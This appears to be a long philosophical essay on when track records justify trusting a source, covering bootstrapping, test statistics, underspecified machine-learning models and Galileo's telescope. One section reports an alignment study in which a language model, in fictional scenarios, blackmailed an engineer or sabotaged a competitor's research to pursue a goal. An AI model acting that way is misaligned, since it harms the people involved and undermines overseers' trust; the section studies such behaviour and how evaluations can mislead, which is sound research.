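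They adapt the case to attack modal security. Suppose Smith already knows about the danger and then learns that the clock has frozen. This undermines her belief, but she already knew that the belief was unsafe and insensitive. To keep the overall risk the same, they add a second substance with a small chance of restarting the clock. A defender of modal security could reply that Smith has learned that her method was reading a frozen clock, which is far less safe than reading a working clock that might freeze. The disagreement is then partly about how to describe her method, as it was with the stuck machine and Fred.

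Explanationism also faces objections. The sunrise example is a problem for any view on which one can know only what helps to explain one's belief, so Bogardus and Perrin have to show that their simple view can allow for knowledge of the future. In mathematics and logic, the problem is instead that a link with the truth may be too easy to find. Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that every logical truth follows from every explanation, including the explanation of a belief that someone got from an authority who had tossed a coin. This link does not make the belief reliable. A defender of explanationism would need to say that a truth can follow from an explanation without making a difference to it.

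Clarke-Doane and Baras also try to explain why a lack of connection seems so damaging. Someone who learns that she hallucinated a glass of water should doubt that there is one in front of her. They think this is because beliefs about glasses are usually unreliable when glasses do not cause them. On their view, a connection matters only as a sign of reliability. Bhogal observes that an explanationist can reverse this and say that safety and sensitivity matter only as signs of a connection.

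Critics have also looked for cases in which someone believes something because it is true but does not know it. Davies (2025) reviews several. In one, a defect makes a clock stop at exactly 8.22, just as Russell looks at it. The clock shows 8.22 because the time is 8.22, but it seems odd to say that he can learn the time from a stopped clock. Explanationists reply that the clock is only just stopping, and that this is the last moment at which he can learn the time from it. Davies finds the reply adequate.

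### A user with only outputs and a record

The owner of the question-answering machine knows its test score but not how it works. If her new questions are similar to the test questions, the score is a good reason to think that the machine could not easily go wrong about them, which is what a defender of safety would look for. Korman and Locke's final principle does not count against her belief either, because she treats the score as her reason, and it supports the next answer much as past sunrises support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow.

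For knowledge, Bogardus and Perrin also require that the machine gave this particular answer because it is true. The owner cannot observe that, but the machine's score is too good to be luck, so the correct answers probably influence what it prints. She can reasonably think that such a link exists without being able to explain it. Field's platonist is in a different position, because platonism itself seems to rule out such a link.

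Someone who has a source's output but no record of its accuracy is worse off. Clarke-Doane and Baras consider a person who believes a mathematical claim because a website says so, with no reason to think the site reliable or unreliable. Her belief may seem unjustified, but they suspect this is because readers imagine an obvious sham. Modal security does not settle whether her belief is justified, because it concerns how a justified belief can lose its justification, not how a belief becomes justified. On Korman and Locke's principle, her belief is undermined unless she is entitled to think that what the website says supports the claim.

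New information can also stop a good record from supporting a source's outputs. The logic machine had passed every check, but the news that it was stuck meant that record no longer supported its last five answers. The answers didn't reveal the fault, since a working machine would also often print "valid". If the user could check the formulas herself, she could find out whether the machine had been right. Otherwise, she would have to depend on someone noticing that it was stuck.

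## Whether a source may be used to vouch for itself

People who have no other way to check a source may try using it to check itself. Sometimes this is useless. A customer who doubts a salesman's honesty learns nothing by asking him whether he is honest, since a liar would also say yes. But scientists use their eyes to find out why eyesight is reliable, and few people think this makes their explanation worthless.

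### Explaining eyesight by looking

Roughly, light bounces off objects into the eye and stimulates the optic nerve, and the brain uses this stimulation to form a picture of the surroundings. Objects that differ in shape or position usually stimulate the nerve differently, so the resulting beliefs are mostly true in the sort of environment people live in. Scientists had to use their senses to learn this, but even Field does not object to that.

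One reason to let a source vouch for itself is that forbidding it seems to leave nobody with justified beliefs about the world. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, sets out the problem. It seems reasonable that we must be justified in believing perception is reliable before we can trust it, but it also seems that we can't be justified in believing this without relying on perception. If both claims are true, perception never justifies any belief. Wright (2011), in *Frictional Coherentism*, notes that the same difficulty arises for memory.

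Many philosophers therefore reject the first claim and hold that people may trust their senses from the start, unless they have evidence against doing so. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) call this a default entitlement.

A default entitlement permits scientists to use their eyes, but it does not show that doing so taught them anything about how reliable eyesight is. A better reason to take their explanation seriously is that their research, even though it relied on eyesight, could have exposed flaws in eyesight, and sometimes did. In the 1660s the French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered that each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. Anyone can confirm this by closing one eye, staring at a mark on a page and moving the page until a second mark disappears.

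### Enoch's explanation of moral beliefs

Enoch's third-factor explanation of why moral beliefs are reliable also seems circular. He does not think moral facts cause anyone's beliefs, so he cannot give a causal explanation like the one about light, and he appeals instead to a third factor that explains both the facts and the beliefs. In a passage quoted in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable* (Baras 2016), Enoch writes that natural selection shaped moral beliefs with the "aim" of survival or reproductive success. "Aim" here is a figurative way of saying that beliefs that helped people survive and have children became more common. He argues that survival is by and large good, so beliefs that promote it will tend to be true.

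Korman and Locke spell out this kind of reasoning for the belief that it is good to feed one's children:

1. Survival is good, at least other things being equal.
2. Feeding children helps them to survive, and this could not easily have been otherwise. So feeding them is good, and that could not easily have been otherwise either.
3. People who believed that it was good to feed their children were more likely to do it, so more of their children lived to have children of their own. People could therefore not easily have failed to believe it.
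4. So people could not easily have been wrong about whether it is good to feed their children.

The third factor is that feeding children helps them survive, which helps explain both why feeding them is good and why people think it is.

Enoch's explanation starts from a moral premise, that survival is good. Biologists can show that food keeps children alive, but not that keeping them alive is good. If survival were bad, evolution would presumably have given people the same beliefs, and many of those beliefs would be false. Enoch has to rely on his moral judgement for this premise, although he is trying to explain why moral judgement is reliable.

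Korman and Locke reject Enoch's explanation, but not because it is circular. If people could not rely on claims that an opponent disputes, one conversation with a thorough sceptic would leave them with no justified beliefs. If they needed independent evidence of a source's reliability before relying on it, they could not trust their senses either.

### Baras on explaining a match

Baras argues that realists can answer Field with even less than Enoch provides. He first asks what sort of explanation a surprising match calls for. If two coins landed the same way on each of 100 tosses, nobody would be satisfied to hear that it was a coincidence, or to be given the physics of each toss separately, as with Bhogal's fifty tosses. An explanation that only slightly raised the probability of the match would not be enough either. If both coins were weighted to land heads about 58.7 percent of the time,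 a perfect match would be twenty times as likely as with fair coins, but still extremely improbable. Baras concludes that we want an explanation on which the match was highly probable, or at least could not easily have failed to occur.

Such an explanation is easier to find when one side of the match could not have been different, as in Clarke-Doane's calculation about necessary truths. If the first coin has two heads, only the second coin's run of heads needs explaining, and the explanation might be that the second coin is heavily weighted. Realists usually hold that basic moral truths, like mathematical ones, are necessary, so Baras thinks realists only have to explain why people were very likely to have the beliefs they have. Realists can leave the details to scientists, since Field asks only that an explanation be possible.

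This argument still assumes that the beliefs are true. If they were necessarily false, explaining why people were bound to believe them would explain why people were wrong. The argument also seems to work for almost any beliefs. If evolution had made people almost certain to believe that cruelty to strangers is good, a realist among them could regard that belief as a necessary truth, explain why everyone was bound to hold it, and conclude that it was no coincidence that they were right.

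Baras himself suspects that something may have gone wrong, and wonders whether realists are entitled to assume their beliefs are true. His separate worry about morality is that people disagree about it so much that whatever explains one person's moral beliefs probably did not make exactly those beliefs likely.

Schechter (2010), in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, objects to the kind of reasoning Baras uses. If the number of New York subway riders were prime every day in March, someone might explain why each person did or didn't travel each day. These facts would entail that the numbers were prime, but it would still be mysterious why they always were. Baras replies that so many separate explanations would leave the whole pattern improbable and therefore would not meet his standard.

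Schechter later gave an example that this reply does not cover. Someone who has seen a great many snowflakes, all with six-fold symmetry, has information that makes it highly probable that all snowflakes have it but does not explain why. Baras could respond that he asked for information about initial conditions, and these observations are not about initial conditions. Schechter sees no good reason for that restriction, since the real explanation concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres on a flat surface, which is not clearly about initial conditions either.

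### Korman and Locke's objection

Korman and Locke think realists run into a problem when they concede that moral facts neither explain moral beliefs nor are explained by them. A concession like this normally undermines the beliefs at once. In one of their examples, someone uses a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, to find out who has a crush on her. When she realises that its answers have nothing to do with who likes her, she should give up the beliefs she got from it, and she can't defend those beliefs by using them as premises.

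Enoch's defenders can reply that the concession undermines her beliefs only because it shows that she could easily have been wrong, which is roughly what modal security implies. People could not easily have been wrong about feeding their children. Korman and Locke answer with the story of Neora, who has a strong intuition that an all-powerful deity exists. She then learns that she is part of a computer simulation. Its designers found by trial and error that they could produce conscious inhabitants only by programming them to believe in such a deity, and the deity, if it exists, had nothing to do with this.

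Neora could argue that her belief in an all-powerful being could not easily have been wrong, because nothing could easily have stopped such a being from existing and she could not easily have existed without believing in it. Even so, she should clearly give up the belief. Korman and Locke conclude that learning where the belief came from undermines it directly, so she may not use it as a premise. They think Enoch likewise loses his entitlement to the claim that survival is good before he can use it.

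Enoch could reply that survival connects people's moral beliefs to the moral facts, whereas nothing connects Neora's belief to the deity. But he can establish this connection only by assuming that survival is good, and that belief presumably has the same evolutionary origin as people's other moral beliefs. Similarly, Jack could know that the proton caused both the streak and his belief only by relying on his implanted habit of believing in streaks.

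If Korman and Locke are right, the explanations for eyesight and morality are both circular but differ in what they imply. The science of vision says that beliefs about tables depend on the tables, while according to Enoch, moral beliefs do not depend on the moral facts in this way. Korman and Locke conclude that realists need to find an explanatory link between the two, not that they must give up their moral beliefs. For example, a realist could identify moral facts with some of the natural facts that shaped people's beliefs, or suppose that a designer who knew the moral facts guided evolution.

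### Schechter's two questions about logic

Circularity is even harder to avoid with logic, because every explanation uses logic. Schechter distinguishes the question of how a faculty works reliably from the question of how we came to have a reliable one. For eyesight, the account of light and the optic nerve answers the first question. We came to have reliable eyesight because ancestors who saw their surroundings accurately were more likely to survive and have children.

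Schechter thinks the first question is easy to answer for logic. Someone might wonder whether it is true that if it is cold and wet, then it is wet or windy. She supposes that it is cold and wet, infers that it is wet, and then infers that it is wet or windy. She concludes that the original statement is true. The rules she followed can never lead from a truth to a falsehood, so people who follow such rules will be reliable without needing anything like perception of the logical facts.

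We need logic to show that the rules of logic never lead from a truth to a falsehood. To defend the rule that lets us infer p from "p and q", we might say that if "p and q" is true, then p is true and q is true, so p is true. The last step uses the rule we are defending. This sort of defence is weak, because terrible rules can be defended in the same way. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules let us infer "p tonk q" from p, and q from "p tonk q". Together they let us infer any statement from any other. Someone who used these rules could start from "snow is white" and conclude that the tonk rules are reliable.

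The second question is harder, because there are many more ways to reason badly than well. Positing a special faculty of insight into logic would not help, since someone would then have to explain how people came to have a reliable one. Schechter's answer, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, is that people have reliable rules because reasoning reliably helped their ancestors survive. In Enoch's account, by contrast, moral beliefs helped people survive because of what they led people to do, whether or not the beliefs were true.

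The philosopher Jack Woods argues that an attack on elementary logic would defeat itself, because the attacker would have to rely on logic. Schechter replies that good arguments sometimes do undermine their own starting points. A mathematician may assume a claim, derive a contradiction from it and reject it. For example, it once seemed obvious that for every condition there is a set of all the things that meet it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Russell found the fault in this way of thinking by using it, as with the blind spot.

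### The petrol gauge

Roxanne believes whatever her car's petrol gauge reads. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence either way. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented her as a problem for reliabilism, and Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning on a typical day:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the reading matches the contents of the tank.

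After doing this on many days with different readings, she notes that the gauge has been right every time. She infers that it is always right, and therefore reliable. This reasoning is bootstrapping, which the clinic manager also had to avoid.

Most people think she has learned nothing about the gauge, because she has never looked in the tank. Titelbaum supposes that her brother uses or refills the car between readings, so she cannot notice anything odd about them. She was certain to record a perfect score whether or not the gauge worked, so by the ordinary rules of probability the score should not change her confidence in the gauge. Comparing the gauge with a dipstick on ten days would have given her evidence, because a needle that stopped at random at one of five marks would agree with the dipstick all ten times only about once in ten million attempts.

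The case is awkward for reliabilists because they seem to have to accept every step. Roxanne's eyes are reliable, so her belief about the reading is justified, and because the gauge is reliable, so is her belief about the tank. The rest is ordinary reasoning from justified beliefs. A philosopher who requires evidence that a gauge works before anyone trusts it can deny that her belief about the tank is justified. Goldman did not want to require such evidence, because toddlers have no evidence that their eyes are reliable.

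His condition about available evidence is little help, since Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge. Reliabilists also cannot simply blame her for generalising. If she knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce from a single reading that it was always right.

### Replies to the bootstrapping problem

Cohen pointed out that other theories have the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it arises for every theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone is justified in thinking the source reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* describes a version with coloured cards. The first card looks red, so I believe it is red, and I conclude that it is the colour it looks. After many cards, I conclude that my colour vision is reliable. Someone who saw red things as green and green things as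 red would reach the same conclusion about her own vision. But theories that rule out this reasoning by requiring prior evidence of reliability seem to lead to scepticism, as the philosopher James Van Cleve argues.

Cohen tries to avoid the problem by reasoning from a supposition. If we suppose that a card looks red, we can reasonably infer that it is red. We can then drop the supposition and conclude that if a card looks red, it is red. Nobody has to look at a card to reason this way, so on this view people can be justified in thinking their colour vision reliable before they use it, and the card test adds nothing. It is odd that anyone could establish this without looking at anything. But the view does explain how eyesight differs from a petrol gauge, if trusting appearances is a basic rule of reasoning and trusting gauges is not. On Wright's theory, as Titelbaum describes it, people are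 likewise entitled to accept without evidence that perception is reliable, but Roxanne needs evidence about her gauge.

Titelbaum instead asks what is wrong with a test like Roxanne's. He tells a story about a king who hears a rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and otherwise by making up convincing ones. The jester will die if he disobeys. He talks all evening, and everything he says happens to be true. It would be absurd if this justified the king in believing the rumour, because he knew beforehand that he would hear such stories. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, which has three features:

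- At the start, the investigator is not justified in believing the claim.
- She knows in advance that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false.
- She knows in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few special cases such as those involving memory loss, a correct theory of justification does not allow no-lose investigations. Reliabilists who think that justified beliefs also justify whatever logically follows from them have to allow such investigations. They could deny that principle, but doing so has a serious drawback. Roxanne could then be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not in believing that the two agree.

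Vogel doubted that a test must be capable of giving an unfavorable result. The process by which a person knows that she is conscious is surely reliable, even though it could never lead her to believe that she isn't. Titelbaum replies that this is not a no-lose investigation, because in a no-lose investigation she would not already be justified in believing the conclusion. Whenever she can ask whether she is conscious, she is already justified in believing that she is.

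Reliabilists could also say that Roxanne's procedure as a whole is unreliable, because every broken gauge tested this way would pass. This is plausible, but it requires describing what she does as testing a gauge against itself rather than as a series of observations and inferences that are each reliable, so the generality problem returns. Another option is to accept some arguments of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes William Alston's view that the past success of sense perception can justify people in believing it reliable, even though they have to use their senses to learn of that success.

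### Circular reasoning that could have failed

Roxanne and scientists who study eyesight both rely on the source they are investigating. But the scientists could have made observations that counted against eyesight, whereas no reading Roxanne could have taken would have counted against her gauge. The scientists might have found, for example, that the blind spot covered most of the retina, or that the eye responded to brightness but not to shape.

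Enoch's explanation is harder to classify. It would fail if biologists discovered that people's moral beliefs resulted from accidents and might easily have been different. But it also assumes that survival is good, and no biological discovery would show that survival is bad. People can reconsider this premise only by using their moral judgement, though they might find that it conflicts with their other moral beliefs.

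Korman and Locke describe a bolder reply, in which a realist admits that only enormous luck could have given her true moral beliefs. She then consults her moral intuitions, finds that one belief after another is true, and concludes that she must have been enormously lucky. Roxanne reasons in a very similar way about her gauge.

Even an investigation that could have failed may miss a fault. When people use their senses to check their senses, they notice a fault only if it produces a conflict, such as one between sight and touch, or between what they predicted and what they later see. A fault that distorted everything in the same way would produce no conflict.

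A check can be useful even if it shares something with the source. Roxanne would read the dipstick and the gauge with the same eyes, but her eyes are not in question, and whatever broke the gauge is unlikely to have altered the dipstick to match. But if she had marked the dipstick by copying the gauge's readings, the two could agree and both be wrong. The same risk arises when one AI system grades a later one.

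## How far a test record reaches beyond the cases tested

A test record, such as a series of checks of Roxanne's petrol gauge against a dipstick, is stronger when it contains more successes and when the next case closely resembles them. When new cases come from the same pool as the tested ones, we can work out what the record supports.

### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose a program answers n test questions without a mistake. Let p be its true failure rate, the share of questions in the whole pool that it would get wrong. The test can't show that p is zero, but it can make high values of p implausible:

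1. The chance that the program gets any one question right is 1 − p.
2. If the tests are independent, the chance that it gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
5. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

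After n tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three. By this rule, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below about 0.1 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the program will be used on, that they are independent, and that someone has marked the answers correctly. If the 3,000 tests are photographs of only 300 patients, ten of each, they are not independent, because a program that fails on one photograph of a patient will probably fail on the others. The evidence may then be little better than 300 tests would provide, which is enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

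### Very low failure rates

A failure rate of 0.1 percent would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to support the claim that a system meets the requirement.

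Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a person's confidence before the test and adjusts it based on the results. In their model, a person with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

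Littlewood and Strigini admit that few people start with no opinion. So they also asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting another million hours. In one of their examples, the person must already have given it a 46 percent chance before the test, so nearly all of the final confidence did not come from the test.

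That much confidence is hard to justify. If a company's last five programs all met the requirement, someone who started with no opinion should still expect about a one in seven chance that the next will fall short. Bridge engineers can do better by loading a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will. If it holds 100 tonnes, they have good reason to expect it to hold 50. Software usually has no such measure of stress, because failures come from particular combinations of events that may be no more extreme than similar combinations that cause no failure.

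Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing continues. When testers did this with one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

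*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the people who wrote the international safety standard IEC 61508 also accept that testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but denied that they had set a fixed limit on what tests could show. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. In such tests, the main doubts concern the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. A company can put a million questions to an AI system overnight, but it also needs a million correct answers. If one in a thousand answers in its key is wrong, a program that matches the key perfectly is also wrong on one question in a thousand.

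The limits of a test record matter most when a single failure would be a disaster. Someone who can tolerate one mistake in a thousand can get adequate evidence from a few thousand tests, if the new cases resemble the ones tested.

### When the new cases differ

A clinic might use a program that passed 3,000 tests on photographs from one kind of camera, then buy a new kind that takes a tenth of its photographs. The tests support a failure rate below 0.1 percent for the old camera but set no limit for the new one. Even after three million more tests with the old camera, the program could still get every photograph from the new one wrong, which would make its overall failure rate about 10 percent.

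Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a program to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays of people with the disease come from one public collection and those of people without it from another. The program scores very well, partly because it uses differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. X-rays held back from the same two collections contain the same differences, so testing the program on any number of them would not expose the problem.

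Vandenburgh argues that users could not know that such a program's answers were correct even if most of them were. A patient who had stood a little differently might have received a different answer, so a belief based on the program is not safe. Reliabilists can explain part of the problem without appealing to safety. As Vandenburgh notes, defenders of computational reliabilism already warn that a program may be less accurate in use than on a carefully prepared test set.

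People's sense of which questions are alike may be a poor guide to how a program will do on them. A teacher who had seen a pupil solve a problem about Anna's apples would see no need to ask the same question about Ben's. But Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which language models' scores shifted drastically when researchers reworded questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems.

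Testing in many places helps, but the number of places matters as well as the number of cases. If a program does well in 20 randomly chosen hospitals, the reasoning behind the rule of three supports the claim that it would do badly in no more than about 14 percent of hospitals. Three thousand photographs from a single hospital provide much less evidence about other hospitals, because they are a sample of one hospital.

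### Programs with equal scores

Developers can train a program twice on the same data and get two versions that have the same test score but behave differently on other kinds of cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many programs that do equally well on cases like those in training. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, one program might learn to recognise cows and another to recognise grass. Both would score equally well on similar pictures, but the second would miss a cow on a beach.

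With underspecification, a program that has learned the right thing can score as well as any other, but the score does not show which program that is. A misleading clue that improves the score is a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Training any program to score as well as possible on those photographs would have favored using the ink.

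To show that this happens in practice, the team trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point in the final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more from copy to copy on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave probabilities that were similarly trustworthy for the four familiar types of camera, but clearly differed in trustworthiness for the fifth.

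The effect was larger for a program that labels everyday pictures. Fifty copies averaged about 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures hardly predicted its score on the distorted ones.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They trained six copies of a speech-recognition system on the same 460 hours of recordings. On unseen recordings of the same kind, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who chose the copy that did best on the first test, which is the usual one, would have picked the copy that did worst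 on the second.

Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied differences in accuracy between groups of speakers. Those differences varied less from copy to copy when the team trained on 960 hours of more varied speech, though some variation remained. Using a larger model may also help. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that copies of larger language models came to agree more closely again late in training, whereas copies of smaller ones never did. Agreement between copies is only partly reassuring, since they could all have learned the same mistake.

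### Training towards the test

A high score is also weaker evidence when developers have trained the program on cases like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* using Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic. They put the model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a competitor's research, and it did so 22 percent of the time.

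The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well, and the rate fell to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1 percent with almost three times as much of this training. But training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Someone who saw only the test score would have thought the problem was almost solved.

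Training worked better when the researchers instead wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These were much less like the test, since the AI had no dilemma of its own and took no action. Training on them improved the test score by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The low score was better evidence in this case because the researchers had aimed the training less closely at the test.

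A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, never misbehaved in this set of tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which it would. They also have only hypotheses about why some of their methods work, which makes it harder to predict what those methods will do in new settings.

### Duede's case against relying on past success alone

*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) argues that past success alone cannot justify believing that a deep-learning model (a large trained neural network) is reliable. The past success of deep learning in general is no basis for trusting a particular model, partly because most failed attempts go unreported. A model's own test score is more relevant, but many different models can be equally successful, and developers can't tell from the score which of them they have. This problem, called underspecification, is central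 to the paper's argument. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied that a test can easily miss the ones that matter. If scientists could see what each model had learned, they could discard those that had learned the wrong thing, but the models are too opaque for that.

Duede then asks whether scientists could trust these models for the same reasons that they trust instruments or experts.

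| What scientists rely on | What justifies relying on it, according to Duede | How a deep-learning model differs |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer or Geiger counter | A physical process connects it to what it measures, and scientists know the conditions in which it works | Its output depends on a mathematical function it has learned, not on a physical process of this kind |
| A computer simulation | Scientists know which principles it applies and when they hold | Nobody knows what general principles, if any, it has learned |
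| A human expert | The expert has reasons that other experts can examine | If it has reasons, nobody can examine them |

Duede concludes that scientists can still be justified in trusting deep learning, but on a new kind of basis that philosophers have yet to describe. Duede proposes that researchers study the models by observation and experiment, as they would study anything else in nature. For example, they can change part of an input and see how the output responds. Duede admits that these methods are immature and often fail to provide the justification needed, so the proposal is more of a research programme than an answer.

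The argument works against anyone who trusts a program in every setting solely because of its score on held-back data. It is less effective against a supporter of the record view who wants results from the setting where people will use the program, such as those of the Swedish mammography trial. Such a trial tests the program that doctors will actually use, so no one needs to identify which of many possible programs the developers ended up with.

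The contrast with thermometers is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Duede accepts that careful tests alone can establish the conditions in which a thermometer works, since people used mercury thermometers before they understood them. A program that no longer changes can be as regular as mercury, and light from a patient's eye affects the photograph it receives. A better reason for treating the two differently is that mercury expands smoothly. If a thermometer is right at 10 and 20 degrees, it will probably be right at 15. A neural network may be right about two photographs and wrong about one that seems to lie between them, so each test of it is evidence about fewer untested cases.

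### Galileo's telescope

Duede counts early telescopes among the instruments that people could reasonably trust before anyone understood them. Astronomers of the early seventeenth century did not know how lenses magnified, and their theories couldn't properly account for refraction, the bending of light as it enters glass. This hardly mattered for objects on Earth, because people could check what they saw. When Galileo showed Venetian senators distant ships through his telescope from the bell tower of St Mark's in August 1609, they could confirm the sightings by waiting about two hours for the ships to become visible to the naked eye.

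When Galileo announced the four moons of Jupiter in March 1610, nobody could check them in that way. There were also reasons to doubt that a telescope that showed ships accurately would do the same for planets. The universities taught that the heavens were made of a different substance from anything on Earth, and the lenses of the time produced blurred edges and false colours. In April, Galileo showed his telescope to scholars in Bologna. Martin Horky, who was there, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on things below but was deceptive in the sky, where it made single stars look double.

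Historians of astronomy such as Albert Van Helden describe how opinion changed as more people obtained good telescopes and saw the same things. In late summer 1610, Kepler borrowed a telescope that Galileo had made. He and his companions each drew the positions of Jupiter's moons in chalk, without looking at one another's drawings, and then compared them. By the end of the year, Jesuit mathematicians in Rome, some of whom had been sceptical, had seen the moons with their own instruments. The moons also moved with a regularity that flaws in a lens could hardly produce, and by 1613 Galileo was publishing predictions of their positions.

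People had mostly accepted the telescope before anyone had an adequate theory of how it worked. Kepler published an account of how combinations of lenses magnify in 1611, but he did not have the exact law of refraction, which first appeared in print in 1637. Still, Galileo may not have worked entirely by trial and error. The historians Yaakov Zik and Giora Hon, whose work Duede draws on, argue that he probably understood that the two lenses had to work together as a system.

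The episode supports the record view, but not the idea that success on Earth was enough by itself, because astronomers also made checks on the heavens that could have failed. Still, observers who all use telescopes can share an error. Stars looked like small discs through early telescopes, and Galileo took the discs to show the stars' true size. In 1637 the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks noticed that stars vanished in an instant when the Moon passed in front of them, although discs of that width should have taken several seconds to disappear. This new kind of test revealed the fault almost two centuries before theory fully explained it. In 1835 George Airy worked out in detail how light spreads as it passes through a telescope's opening and produces the discs.

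### The extrapolator's circle

A complete theory of lenses would have helped Galileo in 1610, but might not have satisfied his critics. They could have accepted it for light from ships and still asked how he knew that light from Jupiter behaved the same way. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) argues more generally that nobody can state in advance every circumstance in which a model will fail. This applies to models based on scientific theory as well as to neural networks, though it is more obvious for neural networks because the case for them depends more on past success.

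In his book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a related difficulty, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose scientists want to know whether a chemical causes cancer in people but have tested it only on rats. The result applies to people if the chemical works the same way in both. But to establish that, the scientists may have to find out how the chemical works in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

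Steel's solution is to compare the two only at the stages where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice, mainly because their livers differ in how well they detoxify it. Scientists can examine that step in human liver cells, which resemble those of rats more than those of mice in this respect. They can then conclude that rats are the better guide without first knowing how often aflatoxin causes cancer in people. *Models and mechanisms* defends this method, called comparative process tracing, as a way to extrapolate despite some relevant differences and limited information about people.

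The method may be less useful when there is nothing yet to examine. A government that wants to know whether a job-training scheme will work in a new city can't inspect the stages by which the scheme works there until it has started. *Extrapolation of causal effects* argues that the method is therefore unlikely to help with typical predictions about policy. It also argues that the alternatives favoured by econometricians are circular, because they require so much information about the new population that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone.

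Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, suggests that many difficulties in research on language models are also problems of extrapolation. The clinic with the new camera faces such a problem. Its program will work as well as before if the new photographs match the old ones in every respect that affects the program's answers, but if the program is opaque, nobody knows what those respects are. The clinic could test the program on new photographs of patients whose diagnoses the clinic already knows, but that would be a new test rather than an extrapolation from the old one.

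The record view still needs some background knowledge, because every new case differs from the tested ones in some way. Tomorrow's photographs will all have later dates than those in the test, and the clinic needs a reason to worry about a different camera but not a later date. General knowledge of cameras and eyes provides that reason, even if nobody can explain why the program succeeds.

The clinic can remedy this with fairly little work. If an eye specialist checks the program's answers on 300 randomly chosen photographs from the new camera and finds no mistakes, the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 1 percent. This method works only for questions whose answers someone can check.

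## Mathematical proofs that can be checked apart from their source

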